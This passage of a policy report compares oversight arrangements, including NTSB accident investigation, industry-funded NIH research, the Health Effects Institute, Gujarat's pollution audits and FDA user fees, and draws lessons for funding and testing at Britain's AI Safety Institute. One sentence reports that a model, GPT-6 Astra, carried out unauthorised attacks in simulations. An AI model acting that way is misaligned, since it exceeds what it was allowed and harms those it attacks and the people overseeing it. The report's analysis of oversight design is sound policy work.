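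Congress was still following the certification reforms in July 2025, when Elias and Tang (2025) listed them among the issues it might examine. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's 2021 recommendations, but two were still open in mid-2026. One was to update the rule for changes to existing models, which would address the weakness that allowed MCAS to pass certification. The other concerned record-keeping and procedures in the FAA group that had agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

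### Why the accident board left the Transportation Department

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and some accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't make rules, ground an aircraft or fine anyone.

When Congress was planning the Department of Transportation, the Senate Government Operations Committee (1966) listed among the main issues the need to keep accident investigation separate from the agency that ran aviation. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as an independent part of the new department. In 1974, Congress removed the board from the department, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of every other federal agency. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation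 Safety Board* explains that the department regulates transport and runs parts of it, including air traffic control, so an accident may reveal the department's own mistakes.

A 2025 crash shows why the board's independence is useful. An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington that January, killing 67 people. A year later the board blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and for failing to review such routes regularly or act on recommendations, according to a bill text from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2026). Investigators who answered to the transportation secretary would have found it harder to publish these findings, because the secretary is also responsible for the FAA.

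The board is less independent of the president, who appoints its members with the Senate's approval. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before the end of Brown's term.

### How companies take part in an investigation

The board has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. It can't employ an expert on every engine and flight computer, so it borrows them from the companies that made or operated the equipment. It calls these organisations parties. An investigation of a major crash goes through roughly these steps:

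1. The board appoints an investigator-in-charge and names the parties. The FAA is one by law. The board chooses all the others for the expertise they can offer, as described in the NTSB's *The Party System*. Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* adds that nobody may represent a party while holding a legal position or acting for claimants or insurers.
2. Party members sign a form issued by the NTSB. They certify that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for a lawsuit.
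3. The investigator divides the work among groups, for example on engines, maintenance and flight recorders. A board employee leads each group, and the companies' engineers supply drawings, records and explanations.
4. The groups write reports limited to facts. Party members can check them for errors, and the board later publishes the evidence in a public file.
5. The board's staff analyse the evidence and draft the conclusions without the parties. A party may send in its own written view of the cause, which also goes into the public file.
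6. Board members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations, usually in public for a major accident.

A manufacturer can give the accident board facts, such as how a valve works, but does not help decide whether the valve caused the crash. If it disagrees with the board, it must put its argument in writing, where the victims' families and other engineers can read it.

The board also has the legal power to enter an accident site, inspect wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas, which are court-enforceable orders to testify or produce documents. It cooperates with companies because their help is useful, but it does not need their permission to investigate.

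### RAND's criticism of the party system

The firewall is better at protecting an investigation's conclusions from company influence than at protecting the evidence behind them. A company facing lawsuits over a crash has a reason to steer investigators towards someone else's mistake, and its engineers may be the only people who know that a relevant test exists.

Jim Hall, then the board's chairman, asked the research organisation RAND to examine this and other weaknesses. The resulting study, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), warned that the companies best able to help an investigation are often the ones likely to be sued. It recommended strengthening the party system rather than abolishing it, and using more experts with no stake in the outcome. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes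 a similar proposal for closer ties with government laboratories and universities. Researchers there would have fewer conflicts of interest but would know less about a particular aircraft than the people who built it.

RAND also found that investigators worked 52 hours a week, compared with an industry average of 42, and that 40% of the most experienced staff who answered a survey said they were getting no training, according to Salon (1999). An overworked investigator with outdated knowledge is less likely to notice what a manufacturer's engineer has left out.

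The board kept the party system and opened a training academy in Virginia in 2003. Better training should help investigators question the companies' experts, but it doesn't give the board another source of expertise.

Much of the controversy at the time concerned TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off New York in 1996, because Boeing was helping to investigate an explosion that its own design might have made possible. In August 2000 the board concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, and named the 747's design, which put heat sources beneath the tank, as a contributing factor. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, the board criticised Boeing's safety assessment and the FAA for missing the flaws in that assessment. These findings are good evidence that manufacturers do not control the board's conclusions, but they can't show whether a company has ever withheld a fact that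 would have changed one.

### Recommendations that need a public answer

The board sends its recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident, often the FAA. Nobody has to adopt them, but the transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to each one addressed to the department. The reply, which is public, must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for adoption or reasons for refusal. Airlines and other companies have no legal duty to reply, though the board publishes their responses too.

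For many years the board has reported that recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. This is impressive for a body without regulatory powers, but it somewhat overstates the board's influence. The board itself judges whether a response is good enough, some recommendations are cheap or already under way, and others take years. The percentage also counts a change to a manual the same as a redesigned fuel tank.

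In March 2025, after the Washington collision, the board urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route while aircraft were using certain runways, and the government promptly did so. But the board found that the FAA had failed to act on earlier recommendations before the collision. A duty to reply to recommendations makes a refusal public, which may embarrass an agency into acting, but it can't force the agency to act in time.

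### Where each body draws the boundary

| | FAA, when it certified the 737 MAX | NTSB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The state pays the FAA's staff; Boeing paid the representatives | The state pays the board's staff; parties pay their own experts |
| Who can withhold access? | Boeing, which did not have to report everything its representatives knew | Companies, only by hiding evidence or defying a subpoena |
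| Who decides? | The FAA, mostly relying on findings by Boeing's employees | The board on the cause; regulators and companies on what to change |
| Who can publish? | The FAA, within limits on trade secrets | The board, which also publishes the evidence |

Both the FAA and the accident board depend on manufacturers' knowledge. The FAA lets company employees judge whether a design meets the rules, while the board gets facts from them but reaches its own conclusions. The board's approach is easier to defend, but applying it to certification would be expensive, because the FAA would need far more engineers to check thousands of routine details that have rarely caused trouble.

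AISI's testing is closer to the accident board's model than to certification, because AISI's own staff run the tests and write the conclusions. But AISI is less able to obtain evidence, because companies give it access voluntarily. The board can compel a manufacturer to hand over evidence, and it starts with wreckage that the company can't take back.

Boeing made the MCAS software more powerful after describing a weaker version to the FAA, and most of the officials who needed to know did not find out. A developer can likewise change a model after AISI tests it but before release, and AISI would need to know about the change to judge whether its results still apply.

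Parliament could copy the duty to reply without turning AISI into a regulator. When AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, no British law required OpenAI or a minister to say publicly how they would respond.

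## Health research paid for by the industries it concerns

The accident board borrows engineers from manufacturers but takes no money from them. Health research agencies take companies' money, as AISI does for the Alignment Project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, accepted a large gift from the National Football League (NFL) for research on brain injuries, and later let five alcohol producers pay for most of a trial of moderate drinking. In both cases the money went through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that Congress created to raise private funds for the agency. Both arrangements ended badly, but the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the government and vehicle makers, has lasted since 1980.

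### The football league and the Boston study

In 2012 the NFL pledged $30 million for research on head injuries. It called the gift "unrestricted", and its commissioner, Roger Goodell, insisted that NIH would decide how to spend it (Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru, 2016, *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study*). The first $12 million went to two groups studying chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease that researchers have found in dozens of dead players and that experts link to repeated blows to the head. The programme also supported six pilot studies on concussion, according to the *Statement on CTE Research* from NINDS, the NIH institute that studies the brain.

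NIH then awarded $16 million to Robert Stern, a Boston University researcher who had criticised the league, for a long-term study of football and brain disease. Doctors can confirm CTE only after death, and Stern's team wanted to find a way to diagnose it in living people. The league had a lot at stake because thousands of former players were seeking compensation from it for brain injuries.

In December 2015 the sports broadcaster ESPN reported that the NFL had backed out of paying for the study. The league called the story inaccurate. The NIH's foundation said the league had been willing to contribute (Office of Rep. DeGette, *Congressional reps*, 2016). In the same document, four Democrats in Congress asked whether the NFL had a veto over NIH research. In the end NIH paid for the study itself.

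Democratic staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated and concluded in a May 2016 report that the National Football League had improperly tried to influence the choice of grantee, although its agreement with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it no say. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the league of using its gift "as leverage to steer funding away from one of its critics". The staff also blamed the Foundation for the NIH for failing to act as an intermediary between NIH and the league.

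They singled out Richard Ellenbogen, a neurosurgeon who co-chaired the league's committee on head injuries. He was also a co-investigator on a competing proposal. According to the report, league officials tried to persuade NIH to fund that proposal instead. Ellenbogen denied trying to influence the process.

The league rejected the allegations. Its spokesman told the league's own news service, in *House Report*, that the league had raised concerns about the study and possible conflicts of interest "through the appropriate channels", and that NIH and its foundation had made the decision. He also complained that no one had spoken to the league's doctors for the report.

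The league was right that NIH made the decision, and Stern kept the grant. A donor may also have a legitimate reason to point out a conflict of interest among applicants or reviewers. But the league's objections were less convincing because one of its senior advisers was competing for the same money. Even without a veto, the league could decline to pay, and NIH then had to find $16 million elsewhere or disappoint the researcher it had chosen.

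Republicans on the same committee thought NIH shared the blame. In September 2016 they asked a government inspector general to investigate whether NIH officials had followed the rules. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans target NIH, not NFL, over brain research* reported that they had evidence that NIH often initiated the exchanges with the league's medical advisers. Officials had also offered a compromise, which could have led the league to believe that its objections were welcome. This shows how officials can undermine a rule against donor influence by continuing to discuss a grant with the donor, though it doesn't excuse the league.

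The NFL's agreement with NIH on concussion research expired on 31 August 2017 with more than half the money unspent. NIH said it would welcome another donation if the terms gave it "broad latitude" over research programmes, according to WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership for Concussion Research With $16M Unspent* (2017).

The NFL later announced where the remaining $16.3 million would go. It gave $7.65 million to a military study of concussion in cadets and athletes, and the same amount to a study of head injuries at 18 hospitals and research centres that NIH already supported. It also gave the NIH institute on ageing $2.25 million, including $1 million of new money, with no restrictions. These were respectable projects, and the league kept its promise to spend the full $30 million on research, but it chose the projects itself after promising in 2012 that NIH would.

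### How officials sold a drinking trial to the drinks industry

Many observational studies have found that light drinkers have less heart disease than non-drinkers, while heavy drinkers have more. On a graph this makes a J-shaped curve. The apparent benefit may not be real, because some non-drinkers gave up alcohol after it had damaged their health. A randomised trial, which assigns people to drink or abstain by chance, could help to settle the question.

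The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of NIH, backed a trial funded largely by alcohol companies. MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies* reports that the trial was to cost about $100 million, with $67 million coming from Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. That is about two-thirds of the total, the same as the maximum share of the AI Biosecurity Lab's funding that OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged.

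Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, use emails released by NIH to reconstruct the negotiations over industry funding for the trial. Two university researchers approached Diageo in 2013. Trade associations and other producers joined the talks, and NIAAA officials met the companies and pressed them for support, although NIH forbids its staff to solicit gifts. This happened before the foundation was involved and before NIH announced a competition for the grant.

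The officials also steered the grant to the researcher they had been working with. They hid the talks from the foundation and some of their own colleagues. When a senior colleague asked about a wine industry blog that mentioned the fundraising, one official wrote to another that "we can't keep him totally in the dark". The foundation was supposed to keep the companies and officials apart, but it could not do so when the officials had already agreed on most things with the companies.

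The companies asked detailed questions about the trial's design. They discussed whether to count breast cancer as an outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, how many people to enrol and how to communicate bad results. One executive suggested a narrower age range. Years before the trial had enrolled anyone, a researcher reassured the industry that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

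The trial was to assign 7,800 people to have one drink a day or none, then compare how many in each group developed cardiovascular disease or diabetes. Reviewers whom NIH later commissioned found that the trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up to assess cancer meaningfully, since cancer often takes many years to develop. The main outcome also left out heart failure. The trial therefore "could show benefits while missing harms".

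The bias in this trial was in the choice of what to measure, so the result would be misleading even if the researcher ran the trial honestly and reported every number correctly. Checking the data afterwards would not have revealed the problem.

The New York Times reported on the fundraising in March 2018, a month after the trial began enrolling people. NIH suspended the trial in May and asked a working group of its advisory committee to investigate. Anheuser-Busch InBev stopped funding it on 9 June, according to Healio (2018). Six days later the committee voted unanimously to end the trial, and NIH director Francis Collins agreed, Scientific American reported. The working group doubted whether the trial's results would be "actionable or believable", in a presentation quoted by PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018).

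By then the trial had spent $11.8 million of the donations and about $4 million of public money, and had enrolled 105 people. The researchers stand by the scientific integrity of their decisions, but even if they are right, few people who disliked the results would have believed them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that officials, researchers and companies produced the biased design together. This seems fairer than blaming the companies alone, since they didn't start the talks. Officials knew that the trial was very unlikely to happen without the companies, so they needed to convince the industry that it would benefit. The companies also wanted NIH's involvement. From the beginning they sought assurances that NIAAA would have a central role, because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings. AI companies that contribute to AISI's grants also gain from the government's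 reputation, though they have much less to gain from any particular result.

### What the alcohol companies learned about policy

The contacts went beyond the trial. Mitchell and McCambridge (2023), in *Interactions Between the U.S. National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, analysed 4,784 pages of emails between three NIAAA leaders and the industry from 2013 to early 2021. After excluding messages that were only about the trial, they found 43 staff who had dealt with or discussed 15 industry bodies.

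The OECD was preparing a report for governments on alcohol policy, and in some of these emails a senior NIAAA official advised a Diageo representative on how to present the industry's objections to it. In December 2014 the official told the representative that one of the report's authors was letting the official choose a new title, and asked, "Any thoughts?" During the same period, NIAAA was negotiating with Diageo over money for the trial.

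Some of the exchanges in early 2013 predate the talks about funding the trial, so the money did not create these relationships. One NIAAA contact at a trade association was a former senior NIAAA employee. But negotiating over a large donation gave both sides more reasons to keep talking. An official seeking $67 million from a group of companies is badly placed to give other public bodies neutral advice about them.

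Another email appeared to show an NIAAA director assuring an executive that the institute would not fund more work by David Jernigan, who studies alcohol marketing. NIH's working group noticed that spending on some kinds of policy research had fallen, but concluded that such changes were not unusual. Mitchell and colleagues wanted further investigation. Spending on a topic can fall for many reasons, so the email is more worrying than the spending figures.

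The question about moderate drinking remained open after the trial ended. In Spain, the University of Navarra is now organising a trial of more than 10,000 regular drinkers, who will either give up alcohol or drink moderately for four years. The European Research Council, a public body, is paying for it, according to *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*. Public funding will not solve every design problem, since four years may also be too short to reveal much about cancer, but it does mean that nobody can say brewers chose the trial's length.

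### An institute funded by two opponents

In 1977 Congress required vehicle manufacturers to test whether their emissions harmed people's health. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates air pollution, distrusted each other's studies. The Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* calls the result "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to pay jointly for research that both sides might believe, and the institute opened in 1980 as an independent non-profit organisation.

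The directors don't represent the funders. The EPA and the companies chose the first directors together, so neither could fill the board with allies. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

The EPA pays for half of the institute's core budget and the vehicle industry pays for the other half. This split is useful because the EPA would like evidence that supports its rules, while manufacturers would like evidence that the rules are unnecessary. Twenty-four manufacturers shared the industry's half in 1986, according to the GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), so each paid about 2% of the budget on average, though the largest presumably paid much more.

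Funders can comment on the institute's multi-year research plans, but they don't choose the projects. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, describes how the institute does this:

1. A Research Committee of outside scientists defines a topic, and the institute invites applications from any researcher.
2. A temporary panel of experts judges their scientific quality.
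3. The Research Committee picks studies that fit together into a programme. It can ask for changes to a project's plan or budget.
4. The board makes a final evaluation and checks that the selection was independent and followed the procedures.

When a study ends, a separate Review Committee assesses it. Its members don't select or supervise projects, so they are not judging their own choices. The institute publishes the results of every study, including those that find no effect, with the committee's commentary. It doesn't recommend regulations, which are the EPA's job.

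### The reanalysis of the Six Cities study

In 1993 Harvard researchers published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin. The difference was closely linked to fine particles, which come from sources such as vehicles and power stations and are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. A larger study using American Cancer Society data found the same link, but weaker.

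The EPA relied heavily on both studies in 1997, when it set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the original data, arguing that such expensive rules shouldn't be based on figures outsiders couldn't check. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and would not publish their records. Instead, Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis.

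The institute appointed a panel to oversee the work and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The team got access to the confidential data, compared samples of it with the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the original calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and added possible explanations that the first researchers had not fully considered, such as exposure to dust at work and, for the larger study, differences between cities in income and climate.

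The original findings held up. Krewski's team found a programming error that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time in the Six Cities study. The team estimated that the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted city, compared with the original 26%. The figure for the larger study rose from 17% to 18%. The second stage qualified these findings but did not overturn them. The risk was concentrated among people with less education, and in the larger study another pollutant, sulphur dioxide, was also strongly linked with deaths.

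The reanalysis supported the EPA's case for limits that many companies opposed, although vehicle makers had paid half of the institute's budget. This is good evidence that the industry did not control the institute. It is weaker evidence of independence from the EPA, which presumably welcomed the result. But the institute later published findings that were less helpful to the EPA. In 2002 researchers it had funded discovered that a software setting had inflated their estimate of the short-term effects of particles on deaths in 90 American cities. The institute had independent experts review the corrected results, which cut the estimate by between a third and a half, and published them in 2003.

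The reanalysis settled whether Harvard's researchers had made a serious mistake or hidden one, but it didn't end the political argument. It appeared in 2000, three years after the EPA had set the limits, and in 2013 Republicans on the House science committee were still trying to obtain the data by subpoena. Some of the critics probably objected to the regulations more than to the statistics, and no reanalysis could have satisfied them.

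The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has supported more than 390 research projects. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to *EPA's Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If the industry matched that, the core budget was about $10 million a year. The EPA also records a further award in 2020. The institute says in *HEI Sponsors* that it "typically" receives balanced funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry. In July 2025, the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, the first EPA office on the institute's list of sponsors. A joint fund can therefore be at risk from its public contributor as well as its private ones.

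### Who asked for the money, who chose and who could leave

| | Football league's gift | Alcohol trial | Health Effects Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid? | The league for the first studies; NIH for the Boston study | Alcohol companies for about two-thirds; the public for part of the rest | The EPA and vehicle makers, usually in equal shares |
| Who solicited the money? | The foundation, as NIH's fundraising arm | Researchers and NIAAA officials who wanted the trial | The EPA's head and company chiefs agreed to share the cost |
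| Who chose the topics? | NIH, within the subject of head injuries | Officials and researchers, in talks with the companies | The Research Committee |
| Who chose the grantees? | NIH, while league advisers objected | Officials, who favoured one researcher | The Research Committee and board, after an open competition |
| Could a funder withdraw? | Yes, from a single study | Yes, and one did | Yes, from the institute but not from a single study |
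| Who could publish? | The researchers | The researchers | The institute, which publishes every result |

The institute's funders can leave, as the NFL did, but they can't withdraw money from a single project because their contributions go into a common budget. A vehicle maker that disliked one study would have to stop supporting all of them, including those it wanted, and the other manufacturers and the EPA would notice. The NFL could refuse a single study and spend the money on others.

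A company has the most influence over research when it has seen the plan but not yet paid. The alcohol trial's funders had even more leverage than the NFL, because they were negotiating before anyone had settled the design, while the NFL had made its pledge before NIH chose Stern.

### What an AI grant programme could copy

Pooling is the easiest feature to copy. AISI could accept company money only for a common fund and require companies to commit before they see the applications, instead of letting funders score them. Some companies might give less, but OpenAI says its grant had no effect on selection, so it would lose little by agreeing to this rule.

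A company may know something useful about an applicant, for example that a proposed experiment has already failed in the company's laboratory. AISI could let funders submit such facts in writing to everyone on the selection panel, along with a declaration of any competing application, and keep a record that auditors could read. A process like this would have let the NFL raise a real conflict of interest without months of private conversations.

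The staff who ask companies for contributions should not choose grants, test models or advise ministers on regulation. NIH had a separate foundation to handle such requests, but its officials bypassed it. AISI would therefore need to forbid its scientists to discuss contributions with developers. This might be awkward in a small field where the same people meet often, but staff could easily understand the rule.

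AISI's researchers now review the final reports of projects they helped to shape. A separate Review Committee of outsiders would help, because it could assess each finished project and publish a commentary with the report. Reviewing all 60 projects would be a lot of work, so AISI might begin with those whose methods it intends to use in its own tests or recommend to ministers.

AISI could also promise to publish every result, including failures, unless publication would be dangerous. Grantees would then not have to ask a funder what they may release. If a result depended on a developer's confidential model, AISI could do what Harvard did and let an independent team check the data without making it public. The developer would have to agree before the research began, since it would be less likely to agree after seeing an unwelcome result.

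Equal funding by opponents is much harder to copy. The EPA and the vehicle makers wanted different answers, whereas ministers and AI companies both hope that alignment research will make AI easier to adopt. Matching every pound from companies with public money would limit the companies' share, but it would not bring in a funder with an interest in unfavourable results. Insurers might have that interest, because they could have to pay when AI systems fail. AISI could also spread the corporate share over more companies, so that no single company provided as much as the fifth of the fund that OpenAI provides now.

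Another advantage the Health Effects Institute has over the Alignment Project is that it doesn't regulate vehicles or test them for the government. If AISI wanted the same arrangement, it could hand the company-funded grants to a separate non-profit and keep only the publicly funded ones.

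## What changes when the evaluated firm pays the evaluator

The alcohol companies paid for research on their product. Many companies also pay for checks on their own conduct, as when a firm hires accountants to audit its books. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, but the effect is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know what an honest audit would have found. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat measured it by changing how some factories got their pollution auditors and then having other engineers repeat the auditors' measurements.

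### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to both the plant and the state's pollution control board.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme's safeguards. The board recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But the board thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

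Audit prices also suggest that some auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

The researchers worked with the board on an experiment covering 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly selected half of the plants, they changed the system for 2009 and 2010 in four ways:

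1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
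4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers back-checked a sample of these plants too, which let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

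### False reports and actual pollution

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant would pass and the reading would still look plausible.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
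| --- | --- | --- |
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the usual system falsely showed a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%, though the table shows that some auditors still skewed their results.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants they had been assigned than for the plants that had hired them. Better auditors joining the experiment therefore can't explain the improvement.

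Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, reports a 28% fall. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

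Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over. Honest audits changed a plant's behaviour mainly when its managers expected the board to act on them. An AI institute's reports could be just as honest but have less effect if no regulator would act on them.

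### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment showed that the four changes together made auditors more truthful. Every plant in the new system got all four, so the results don't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. It would be a mistake to cite them as proof that company money alone corrupts an auditor.

The evidence is weaker for some parts of the reform. The pollution that assigned auditors reported had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all the assigned auditors at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Higher pay probably did not work just by making audit firms richer, since a richer firm could have afforded better work for all its clients, and the firms that worked in both systems did better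 work only for some of theirs.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, and that incentive would work against the back-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would still have a reason to skip it. The experiment did not test this argument, which is based on incentives, but it seems right.

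In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software that gives neither plants nor officials any choice of auditor. J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed cost for the audit. This is not quite the system the researchers tested, because they had raised the money for the experiment themselves. Charging plants again is reasonable if the main problem was that they chose their own auditors.

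The findings may not carry over to every industry, because large accounting firms have reputations to protect and a small audit firm in Surat may not. But Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

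### Drug companies' fees to the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines can go on sale, and it collects fees from the companies that make them. Congress introduced the fees in 1992 because reviews were slow. At the time, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues for renewing the fees. The median approval time is now 12 months, or eight for priority drugs. The Chamber gives the fees all the credit, which is probably too much, but extra reviewers must have helped.

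A drug company pays the FDA once when it applies for approval and then every year for each approved product. In the 2025 financial year, an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million and the annual fee was about $404,000, according to slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). Small businesses making their first application and applicants with treatments for rare diseases can get a waiver.

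The law sets out how to calculate the fees. The FDA starts with the previous year's base and adjusts it for inflation, workload, hiring and the size of its reserves. It then sets the rates so that annual fees raise 80% of the total and application fees raise 20%. This split makes the FDA's income depend less on how many companies apply in a given year.

The fees that drug companies pay the FDA go into a common fund. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* describes the payments as "not a fee for service", meaning a company's $4.3 million isn't set aside for the review of its own drug. The company can't choose its reviewers or take the application to a more lenient agency if it wants to sell the drug in America.

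The fees have nonetheless become the main source of money for drug reviews. They covered 7% of the programme's costs in 1993 and 78% in 2024. In 2025 the FDA spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from Congress on the programme, so companies paid 77%. By law, Congress can't replace all of its own money with fees, but the required minimum of public spending was only $288 million in 2025.

### What the fees buy

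In return for the fees, the FDA promises to work to deadlines. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within eight. It has 42 such goals and usually meets those for new drugs.

A deadline requires the FDA to decide on an application, but not to approve it. According to preliminary FDA figures for applications filed in the 2024 financial year, the agency approved 76% of those with priority and 68% of the others in the first round of review. A company that has paid millions of dollars therefore still has a substantial chance of being turned down, at least at first.

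The fees also affect which work gets done. From 1993 to 2002 they paid only for reviewing new drugs. From 2003 the FDA could also spend a limited amount of the money on the safety of drugs already on sale. Companies stood to gain from quick reviews and had much less reason to pay someone to look for problems afterwards. The reactor developers' control of nuclear safety research had a similar effect.

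### Negotiating the 2027 renewal

The law authorising the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter", which lists what the FDA will do with the money. The latest talks took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. The two sides discussed the letter's wording, and in February the industry proposed changes to a draft passage on patients' experiences, according to *PDUFA VIII*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation.

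The FDA published the proposed letter in August 2026, held a public meeting in September and took written comments until mid-October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027 (timetable from Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). The FDA also consults patients and other groups along the way and publishes minutes of the talks. But the companies help draft the deal, and most other people can comment only once a draft exists.

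The process of review is hard to separate from policy, though FDA officials say that the talks cover process, with "no discussion of policy". The 2026 letter includes a proposal to encourage companies to run early trials in the United States, which RAPS describes as a priority of the Trump administration. The time a reviewer gets to examine a drug is also a matter of process, and it could affect public safety. The new letter keeps the current letter's goals for reviewing new drug applications.

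No single company can threaten the FDA by refusing to pay, but the industry as a whole has some leverage, because the agency would lose most of its drug review budget if Congress let the fees lapse. A lapse would also hurt the companies, because their applications would wait longer, and the Chamber is urging Congress to renew the fees early. An FDA official said in November that the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. The industry gets more of its influence from helping to write the FDA's commitments every five years than from any threat to stop paying.

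### Did deadlines make drugs less safe?

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known evidence that the deal with industry did harm. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, they found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that these drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times those of drugs approved at other times, and their odds of getting a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

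These estimates were very imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were compatible with anything from a modest difference to a very large one.

The FDA immediately disputed the study. Its analysts couldn't reproduce the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). If so, the drugs approved at other times were a small and possibly unusual group. That July, KFF Health News reported that Carpenter and colleagues had revised their analysis and still found a link between approvals just before the deadline and safety problems (*Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

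Even if the link is real, it could have more than one explanation. Reviewers may have rushed, or the drugs whose reviews lasted until the deadline may have been the ones with worrying data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 study by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Its evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

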